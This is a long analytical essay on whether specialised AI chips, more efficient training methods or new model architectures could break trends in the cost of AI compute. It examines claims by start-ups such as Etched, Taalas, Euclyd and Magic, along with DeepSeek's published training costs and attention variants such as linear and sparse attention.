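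In 2024 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured more than 446 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras's service and found that the answers were as good as those of the 16-bit original, according to a statement that TechPowerUp reproduces. A single GPU with 8 TB/s of bandwidth could produce at most 57 tokens a second at 16 bits. But Cerebras's service used several whole wafers, so several GPUs are a fairer comparison. Eight of those GPUs could each read an eighth of the parameters and reach a theoretical limit of 457 tokens a second, minus the time lost exchanging results. The measurement shows that SRAM can produce answers very fast, but it doesn't show whether those answers cost little to produce.

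The start-up d-Matrix places its arithmetic circuits inside the memory, so most parameters don't have to be moved. Supporters expect this to cut power use sharply, which would matter a great deal to forecasts that treat electricity as the limit on growth. However, the memory cells and arithmetic circuits have to share the same space, and the circuits suit only a narrow set of operations. Dataflow chips such as SambaNova's are less drastic. They pass each result straight to the circuit that needs it next instead of sending it back to memory, but software has to plan a new route through the chip for every model.

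### Building the model into the chip

Etched's first design, Sohu, fixed the structure of the Transformer in silicon but left the parameters adjustable. It could run language models from any company, but not the systems that choose advertisements on Instagram, the original versions of many image generators, or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. Etched admitted that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the Transformer.

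Etched did not keep to this bet. It announced its first working chip in June 2026, and the models running on it included Mamba, which is not a Transformer (Etched, 2026). A month later the company described its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and told customers that they no longer had to gamble on one type of model. The new system also combines SRAM with HBM and runs its circuits at low voltage to save power. Etched had a stronger interest than anyone in showing that a Transformer-only chip was worth the loss of flexibility. Its decision to build a more general chip is therefore evidence against the most extreme form of specialisation, although the company may still have a large advantage over GPUs.

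Taalas, a Toronto start-up, went further than Sohu by building the model's parameters into the chip. Its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The parameters are stored in permanent memory whose transistors also do the multiplication, so the chip has no HBM and needs no liquid cooling. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's founder, Bajic, claims that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous record, and that the hardware costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power.

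Users can still change how much text the model takes into account, and they can attach small extra tables of parameters that adjust its behaviour. Any other change requires new chips. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports that Taalas needs to change only two of the chip's metal layers for a new model, and Bajic says the company can turn a model it receives into working hardware in two months. But an owner would still have to replace the chips whenever a better model came out. The chip also cannot train a model, because training changes the parameters.

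Size is another problem. At 815 square millimetres, the HC1 is about as large as a chip can get without using a whole wafer, but it holds only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would fill 125 chips, each with a different part of the model built into it. To fit even 8 billion, Taalas compressed the parameters to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic concedes made the answers somewhat worse. He promised a denser second generation with standard 4-bit numbers, and planned to put a frontier model on it by the winter of 2026.

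In August, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, AMD, agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to 박 (2026). Nvidia had already paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

These deals suggest that unusual designs have real value, since the companies with most to lose from them are paying billions. But the deals weaken the premise that each design will follow its own trend. If Nvidia and AMD combine the new circuits with their GPUs, the gains will appear in the same price series that forecasters already extend. People who expect a break could reply that the series would then jump, but that would depend on how much of a buyer's work the new circuits could do.

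### Computing with light, analog signals and noise

Some researchers want to replace digital arithmetic altogether. Optical processors encode numbers in beams of light and calculate by letting the beams pass through or interfere with one another. One company, Olix, is developing processors that use light both to move data and to calculate, according to IO+'s *Euclyd wants to raise €100 million and take on Nvidia* (2026). In 2025 engineers at the American company Lightmatter reported running ResNet, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model from 2018, on an optical processor. The largest original version of BERT had 340 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

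Analog in-memory computing stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore do thousands of multiplications in a single step, without fetching the parameters from separate memory. The weakness is noise, which limits precision. IBM researchers reported in 2023 that they had run a speech-recognition network across five analog chips, but it had 45 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 9,000 times as many.

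Thermodynamic computers use random noise to compute. Engineers design a circuit so that its random fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, then measure samples or averages instead of calculating them. An early prototype from the company Normal Computing had eight linked cells and inverted eight-by-eight matrices. It is a useful demonstration of the physics, but it is not yet a neural network.

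Forecasters can't rule out sudden progress in any of these fields, but the known demonstrations used models too small to provide much evidence about cost at the frontier. Optical and analog chips also have to convert numbers into light or current and back again, which uses energy that figures for the core calculation may omit.

### How much the start-ups' claims are worth

In 2024 Etched announced that a server with eight of its Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and replace 160 H100s, so each chip would do the work of twenty. Etched expected utilisation of over 90%, against about 30% on a GPU. The higher utilisation accounts for a factor of three, so each Sohu would also have needed nearly seven times the H100's peak arithmetic speed.

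Etched had no working chip at the time and wouldn't have one for another two years, and its figures for Nvidia's next generation were estimates. ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports that Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street is also an investor, but it tested the hardware before buying, so its purchase is better evidence than a specification sheet. But in its July announcement, Etched promised more tokens per dollar and per watt without giving figures, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the claimed twentyfold gain the hardware delivers.

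Taalas's claim has a firmer basis because the chip exists and the public could try it online. *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who had worked with the company, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second, compared with about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. However, Taalas ran its own tests, and *Hardwired* found no independent ones three weeks after the launch. *Hardwired* reports a 74-fold speed advantage over Nvidia's H200, but this compares speeds for one user, and an H200 can serve a large batch of users and produce far more in total than it gives to any one of them. Estimates of the cost saving vary widely. Financial Express reports a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens against 20–49 cents on GPUs, which would be 27 to 65 times cheaper, yet the same article describes the overall saving as tenfold.

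Euclyd claims to be a hundred times better than its leading competitors in energy use and cost per token. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026), from 2 December, says the company's first chip demonstrated the gain in energy efficiency, but later attributes the hundredfold figure to the company's projections for a rack of 32 chip packages, which it plans to have in full production in 2028. In July, IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* (2026) explained that the company based the figure on the modelled performance of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta.

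Euclyd's first chip has run a complete language model in the laboratory, and IO+ gives its energy use as 4.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each multiplication and addition. Euclyd expects the rack to produce 7.68 million tokens a second from 125 kilowatts, or about 16 millijoules per token. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so at 4.1 picojoules the arithmetic alone would take 70 millijoules, more than four times that. Euclyd hopes to get below 1 picojoule by moving from an 8-nanometre to a 2-nanometre manufacturing process. Even at 1 picojoule, the arithmetic would use all the power and leave none for memory. Using shorter numbers might reduce the energy further, but the projection depends on chips that Euclyd has not yet made.

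An H100 running at its 16-bit peak and drawing its rated 700 watts uses only about 1.4 picojoules for each paired multiplication and addition. More efficient arithmetic alone therefore could not cut energy use a hundredfold. Most of the reduction would have to come from the energy GPUs use to move data or waste while waiting for it, and processing inputs in large batches already avoids much of that use.

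On 3 December 2026 Majestic Labs released an analysis in which its Prometheus server supports up to 23 times as many AI agents per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a system from the Blackwell generation. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that the company used records of real agent sessions to simulate thousands of agents running in parallel, with models of 2 and 5 trillion parameters. The costs included the purchase price and five years of electricity. Long sessions with such large models favour a server with a lot of memory, and Majestic chose both the workload and the price assumptions. It has not delivered the server to any customer yet and plans to start in early 2027.

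Majestic claims a 23-fold advantage over Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but an eightfold advantage over the next one, Vera Rubin. By Majestic's own analysis, Nvidia improved almost threefold on this workload in one generation, and two more improvements of that size would cancel the rest of the lead. A start-up that takes three years to go from a design to large-scale production has to beat the GPUs on sale at the end of that period, but most of the published claims compare a future product with a current or recent one.

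## The case that a cheaper training method will break the trend

A better training method needs no new hardware, so a company can use it for its next model soon after a researcher finds it. Forecasters would get much less warning of a better method than of a new chip.

Past forecasts such as Cotra's were also wrong mainly about training efficiency. Efficiency is harder to forecast because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their training methods secret, whereas chip makers publish specifications. A frontier company could therefore use a large gain for months before an outsider could add it to a forecast.

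The reasoning models of 2024 were a surprise of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found them as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Another analysis it lists explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

The human brain offers some reason to think much larger savings are possible. A common estimate puts its speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so thirty years of life come to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A person also hears and reads far fewer words in that time than the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train the model. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and evolution had already shaped the brain long before a person starts learning. But unless the estimate is far too low, today's methods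 have a lot of room to improve.

### Less arithmetic, and cheaper arithmetic

A mixture of experts reduces the number of FLOP per token by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token (DeepSeek, 2024). In most of its blocks, 256 small feed-forward steps, called experts, replace the single large one. A router scores each expert by comparing the token's list of numbers with a list that represents the expert. The token goes to the eight highest-scoring experts, and the model adds their outputs together, with more weight on the higher scores. Every token also passes through one shared expert.

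Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek added a number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affected which experts a token went to, but not how much each expert's output counted, so balancing the load did little damage to the model's predictions.

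DeepSeek had measured the saving on a smaller scale earlier in 2024. It trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts and a 7-billion-parameter dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, on the same 2 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did about as well with 40% of the computation, a compute efficiency gain of 2.5, but the chips had to hold more than twice as many parameters in memory.

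Eight-bit numbers let a chip work up to twice as fast, but they cover a narrow range. If one value in a table is unusually large, the software has to scale down the whole table to fit it, and small values can round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also moved running totals into a 32-bit format after every 128 multiplications, because the chip's own totals kept only about 14 bits. The company tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on roughly 1 trillion tokens. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

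Four-bit training is newer. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version. Nvidia's newest chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, though a full training run speeds up less because some steps still need numbers with more bits. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an unofficial technical summary, describes a different use of 4-bit numbers in DeepSeek's V4 models. Training imitates 4-bit rounding so that the models' experts still work when stored in that format, which reduces the cost of running the models but not necessarily of training them.

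*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the savings from optimisations that make better use of hardware always have a ceiling, and that engineers need a lot of such optimisation just to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster. A break in the trend would therefore have to come from methods that let a model learn more from the same amount of arithmetic.

### Learning more from each calculation

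An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change the parameters after each backward pass. The standard optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter, while the newer Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once. The raw changes to a table are usually strong in a few directions and very weak in the rest, and Muon evens them out so that weak but useful signals also affect the model. In 2025 Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reported that Muon matched AdamW's performance with about 52% of the training FLOP, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency.

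Other estimates of Muon's speed-up are lower. The American start-up Poolside found that it sped up training by only about 15%, according to Inc. Russia. Researchers who tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals found that optimisers like Muon were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster for models with 1.2 billion. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from comparison with a badly tuned baseline.

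Better data can reduce training compute more than a better optimiser can. In 2024 researchers used a small classifier to score web pages and kept only the top tenth. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because Meta trained its small model for much longer than was efficient so that it would be good but cheap to run.

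Data selection can also raise test scores without making a model more capable in general. Researchers compared models with equal pre-training compute and found that newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones. The difference almost vanished when they trained every model on the same set of similar questions.

Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. Researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2024 that pre-training went about three times faster when they mixed ordinary web pages with versions a model had rewritten in clearer styles. That figure excludes the computation used for rewriting. Companies disagree about whether synthetic data is worth using in pre-training. Microsoft AI (2026) used none in pre-training its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and tried to remove AI-generated text from the data it collected.

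In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can also give a probability for every word that might have come next, which is much more information, or write out complete solutions for the student to imitate. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But developers had to train the teacher first, so distillation raised the total compute by 3%. This makes it a poor way to build the first model at a new level of capability.

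Epoch AI suspects that most past gains in training efficiency came from better data rather than better algorithms. Companies pay a lot for data, and Surge AI, which sells it, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. If a company saves compute by buying expensive data, its costs fall by less than its compute use does.

People who expect a break in the trend point out that gains from different methods can multiply. Multiplying the published figures for mixture of experts, Muon, filtering and rewriting gives 2.5 × 1.9 × 6.6 × 3, or about 94. The true figure would be much lower, because filtering and rewriting partly fix the same problem and several of the baselines were weak. But a combined tenfold gain is believable. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment comparing several families of published models, finds a more than tenfold gain on HellaSwag, a common-sense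 test, without distillation or synthetic data.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 11.5 times as much compute, yet V3 did better on many tests.

Pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour and published these costs:

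| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with what other developers achieve. During pre-training, each H800 did about 340 trillion useful FLOP a second. Meta's reported chip-hours for Llama imply almost exactly the same rate on the H100, which has the same peak speed. So DeepSeek did no more arithmetic per chip-hour than Meta, even though it used 8-bit numbers and Meta used 16-bit ones. The shorter numbers probably made up for the H800's slower connections and for the heavy traffic between experts on different chips, which occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. Nearly all of V3's advantage in chip-hours therefore came from needing fewer FLOP.

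DeepSeek said the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and trial runs. The table also omits salaries, data and the training of R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. If the final run accounted for a similar share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total research compute bill was between $25 million and $58 million.

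Investors paid little attention when DeepSeek published these numbers in December 2024, but they reacted a month later, after R1 and DeepSeek's chatbot had become popular. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Malay Mail's *China’s DeepSeek just made long-context AI cheaper* (2026) describes a wider sell-off of AI-related shares and talk of a "Sputnik moment". Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on chips, but those billions also paid for research, inference and future models.

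That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was on trend at best. He thought training costs normally fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was somewhat weaker than American models developed about a year earlier. On those assumptions, a cost of about an eighth of theirs would have been normal. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But Epoch AI, which has no such stake, also sees DeepSeek's inventions as part of the existing trend.

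The 11.5-fold gain over Llama is far larger than the 1.6-fold gain that five months of progress at threefold a year would give, but much of the gap reflects Llama's conservative design. Meta had chosen a dense model because it was easier to train reliably, at a time when other companies were already using mixtures of experts. By April 2026, DeepSeek's lead over Chinese rivals had also disappeared, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). V3 is good evidence that one company's costs can be a tenth of another's, but weak evidence that the best available training methods had suddenly become much more efficient.

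### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic, an American start-up that wants to automate coding and AI research, announced a much larger gain on 8 September 2026. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for about $0.5 million. A base model has finished pre-training but has had no post-training.

The comparison uses bits per byte, a measure on which lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. The score is the total loss over a text divided by the text's length in bytes, so it does not depend on how each model splits text into tokens.

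On private code, V4 Pro's base model scored 0.202 after 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Magic's model scored the same after 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-3. V4 Pro therefore used 61 times as much compute, but Magic reports a factor of 48, which it read from a curve fitted through several of its runs. A cost of $0.5 million for Magic's run is plausible, since it implies about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, somewhat less than the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ an H100 delivers at $3 an hour and 40% utilisation. Magic's claim therefore depends entirely on the training method.

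Magic ran the same comparison with four open base models on three kinds of text:

| Times less compute than | Private code | Research papers | Solutions to maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic took several precautions. Much of the code came from private collections it had bought from other start-ups, and it removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. It could not remove those that overlapped with its rivals' training data, but any such overlap would have improved the rivals' scores. It also asked Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, to check the rivals' scores. Fireworks did not test Magic's model, and outsiders cannot test it because Magic has not released it.

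Small differences in loss correspond to very large differences in compute. V4 Flash had a loss of 0.206 on the private code, 2% worse than V4 Pro, with about a quarter of the training compute. Magic needed ten times as much compute to lower its loss from 0.202 to 0.194. Suppose Magic's training data resembled the test code more closely than DeepSeek's did, and this lowered Magic's loss by 2%. Removing that advantage would cut Magic's compute gain from 48-fold to about 15-fold, based on the slope of its curve.

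The results give some reason to suspect such an effect. Magic's advantage over V4 Pro is 120-fold on computer science papers, the field closest to its business, but only 29-fold on physics papers and 21-fold on maths papers. A separate problem is that Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, wrote the maths solutions. A model trained on similar AI-written solutions would predict them more easily, which could help explain the 127-fold gain. But even the smallest number in the table is 15, so such a bias would have to be large to explain the whole result.

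DeepSeek V4 Pro is also fairly easy to beat on efficiency, since it used more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2 and scored only slightly better. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient. Dividing the Kimi K2 row by these numbers makes Magic 12 to 23 times as efficient as Kimi K3 and 9 to 18 times as efficient as Muse Spark. With efficiency improving threefold a year, even a ninefold gain is two years of progress. Magic gives no estimate for OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, because those companies do not release their base models. If any of them has found similar improvements, Magic may have caught up with the frontier rather than passed it.

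Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, with Muon and rewritten text, so these familiar techniques can't account for much of Magic's gain over it. Magic attributes its result to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, but does not say what they were or how much each contributed. It also does not report its models' active parameters or training tokens. A run of 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP could have trained 10 billion active parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, or 50 billion on about 530 billion tokens. The smaller model would cost roughly a fifth as much to run, which matters for reinforcement learning as well as for customers.

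The $0.5 million excludes the cost of finding the method, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million did. Magic lists three earlier generations of models, which took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in total, about 40 times as much as the $0.5 million run. Magic's largest current run used ten times the compute of the $0.5 million run and cost about $4 million. At that price per FLOP, the three earlier generations would have cost about $16 million to train, and smaller experiments would add to this.

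### From a base model to a finished one

Customers want a model that follows instructions, writes working software and notices its own mistakes, and these abilities come mostly from post-training. Microsoft AI describes its base model as having broad knowledge but no specification of how it should behave. A finished frontier model has also had extensive reinforcement learning, which Magic's comparison leaves out.

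Post-training can easily change how models rank. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that further fine-tuning raised V4 Flash from 40 to 50 points on Artificial Analysis' index of useful tasks, past the 44 points of V4 Pro, a much larger model with a better base. Magic found that Nemotron 3 Ultra beat V4 Pro overall on prediction but does worse on benchmarks after reinforcement learning, and suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

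Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 has only 8 billion active parameters but scores higher than V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench, a test of long computer tasks. Poolside trained the model to check its work and keep going when an approach failed, and says it did not necessarily make the model more intelligent (The Decoder, *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*). On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Laguna scores 40.4% when it reasons before answering and 16.5% when it doesn't. Bits per byte on a fixed text would not measure the benefit of either the training or the reasoning.

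Low prediction loss is still valuable because reinforcement learning works better on a better base model. Magic ran a short test of this on its largest current model. After reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training, the model solved more than 90% of the problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students. This is promising, but competition problems have short answers that software can check, and Magic found signs that some other companies' models had already seen AIME problems in training. Magic has published no comparable results for long software projects, the work it wants its models to do.

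How much money the method would save a frontier company depends on how the company divides its compute between pre-training and post-training. If each took half, a fiftyfold saving on pre-training alone would cut the total cost by 49%. The benefit would be larger if the method also produced smaller models, which need less compute to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, or if the company spent the freed compute on more post-training and got more capability from it. Magic plans to work on reinforcement learning for long tasks next, and says it intends to release its model.

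## Architectures that could replace or change the Transformer

Some of Magic's undisclosed changes are to the model's architecture. An earlier change of architecture brought a large gain, when Transformers replaced LSTMs, the recurrent networks used in earlier language models. Most current candidates to succeed the Transformer change its attention step, because attention needs more computation per token as the text gets longer.

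### What attention costs

In full attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The model compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and uses these to average the values. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from a project that makes software for running models, puts the total at about N²/2 comparisons for a text of N tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples this work, while the work involving the parameters only doubles.

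Each comparison takes about 2 FLOP per number in the query, and adding in the value takes about 2 more. A token looks back over half the text on average, and the parameters need 2 FLOP each per token. Dividing one by the other gives:

attention arithmetic ÷ other arithmetic ≈ query length × blocks × text length ÷ active parameters

The ratio is the same in training, because adding the backward pass triples both quantities. The table gives the ratio for Llama 3.1 405B and for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, 93 blocks and queries of 12,288 numbers. Only 24 of its blocks use full attention, so the middle column describes a hypothetical version in which all 93 do.

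| Length of text | Llama 3.1 405B | K3 with full attention throughout | K3 as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| 128,000 tokens | 65% | 141% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 510% | 1,100% | 280% |

K3 spends a smaller share of its arithmetic on attention than Llama does. If K3 used full attention in every layer, its share would be larger than Llama's, because its mixture-of-experts design does less arithmetic outside attention.

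Developers do most pre-training on short texts. DeepSeek started its V4 models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, according to *DeepSeek V4*. For V3, training on longer texts took 4% of the chip-hours. If attention had required no computation, Llama's main pre-training would have taken about 4% less arithmetic. A more efficient form of attention therefore can't by itself make pre-training ten times cheaper. To do that, a model with a new architecture would have to learn more from the same amount of arithmetic.

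Long texts are much more common in inference and reinforcement learning. Reading from memory is often the bigger problem there, because a GPU rereads its cache of keys and values for every new token. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) identifies this as a key limit on the speed of inference and reinforcement learning.

### A memory that does not grow

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. For each token, the model multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the table. It reads from the table by multiplying it by a query. The work per token stays the same however long the text is.

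The disadvantage is that the stored information overlaps. If a text says that someone lives in Beijing and later that she has moved to Shanghai, simple linear attention may return a blend of the two cities. Newer versions read what the table holds for a key, then write only the correction. They also let old information fade. But a table for keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 associations without interference, so the model still loses detail in a long text.

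State-space models such as Mamba work in a similar way. They carry forward a fixed-size summary, and each new token determines how much of it they keep and what they add. Models that rely entirely on such a summary have stayed well below frontier size. RWKV, one of the larger ones, reached 14 billion parameters in 2023.

The benefit of linear attention also depends on text length. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention was faster than full attention only at about 8,000 tokens or more, so linear attention offers little for ordinary pre-training.

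### Hybrids

Most large models that use these methods keep some full attention. *KVBuffer* (2026) explains that the full-attention layers preserve the ability to retrieve particular details, while the linear layers save memory and time. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the largest Qwen3.5 model in its comparison has 397 billion parameters and full attention in 15 of 60 layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H has 56 billion parameters, with 54 Mamba layers and 10 attention layers. Other hybrids, including Google's Gemma 4, reduce computation with layers that attend only to a short window of recent tokens.

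K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At launch, it scored just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This is good evidence that a model can replace three quarters of its full attention and stay close to the frontier.

Moonshot AI had compared the hybrid with full attention more directly on a smaller model, Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. In training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, it found that the hybrid did better on a range of tasks. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid ran at about the same speed as full attention with a context of 4,000 tokens, 4 times as fast at 128,000 and 6.3 times as fast at a million. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives the times at a million tokens as 1.84 milliseconds per token for the hybrid and 11.48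 for full attention. These are the developer's own results, and they show faster inference at equal or better quality, but not a large cut in training compute.

Published memory savings can overstate the benefit of hybrid designs because they can include savings from compression. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 24 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, about 107 times less than a conventional model of the same depth and width. But that conventional model stores its keys and values uncompressed. On the same assumptions, a version of K3 with full attention in every layer and compressed storage would need about 93 gigabytes. Linear attention therefore reduces the cache by a factor of about 4, and compression, which DeepSeek was already using in 2024, reduces it by a factor of about 27. *Prefill-as-a-Service*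 (2026) similarly divides a 36-fold saving in another hybrid, Ring-2.5-1T, into a factor of about 4.5 from compression and about 8 from the mix of layers.

In hybrid models, the compute needed by the few remaining full-attention layers also still grows with the square of the text's length. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that at long context these layers take up most of the time a hybrid needs to produce a token.

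In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot does claim a gain in training, putting K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That figure combines the effects of the new attention, a sparser mixture of experts, better connections between layers, and improved data and training recipes. The combined gain is still slightly less than the threefold improvement that Epoch AI's trend implies for a year.

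### Choosing which tokens to read

Learned sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the full attention step uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) gives their number as 2,048, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text and 0.2% of a million-token text. If the indexer misses a relevant token, that layer can't use it.

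The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* puts the indexer's arithmetic at about a tenth of the main attention step's. If scoring a token takes a tenth as much computation as attending to it, the total saving can never exceed tenfold, however long the text is. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) finds that at long context the indexer now takes more time than the attention step itself, and proposes letting layers reuse earlier selections.

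DeepSeek reduced compute and memory use further in V4 by compressing the cache before searching it. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and select the most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and read all the merged entries. With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although it has a third more active parameters. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the method works at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further savings from layers that share one cache and store it in 4-bit numbers.

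DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.2 by continuing to train an existing model, and Z.ai has since used the same mechanism in its GLM-5 models. A developer can therefore adopt this kind of change quickly and without paying for a new pre-training run. It lowers the cost of processing long texts but leaves most of the cost of pre-training unchanged. DeepSeek trained V4 with ordinary attention at first and introduced sparse attention only when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens.

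### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks, fill in many of them at once rather than in sequence, and revise the uncertain ones over several passes. The chip reads the parameters once per pass instead of once per token, so it can use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. In 2025 the American company Inception reported that its coding model Mercury generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on an H100 chip. That year, researchers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters by converting an ordinary language model.

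The advantage shrinks when a GPU serves a large batch of users, because its arithmetic units are already busy and the extra passes add work. Training does not get cheaper, and the conversion required a conventional model that had already been trained. Most of these models also use a Transformer to fill in the blanks, so they change how it produces text but keep much of the architecture.

### Small models that reason without words

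Some researchers want models to reason without writing out the steps. A small network repeatedly applies the same calculation to its internal numbers and produces text or a picture only at the end. Two such models, HRM and TRM, became known in 2025 for solving puzzles with 27 million and 7 million parameters respectively. The usual tests, according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025), are hard Sudokus, mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, and ARC-AGI. In ARC-AGI, a solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

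In August 2026, the American company Pathway published results for BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that reads a puzzle's examples into a fixed-size memory, then refines its answer internally. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest effort, scored 34.2% for about $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut, about 11 times as much.

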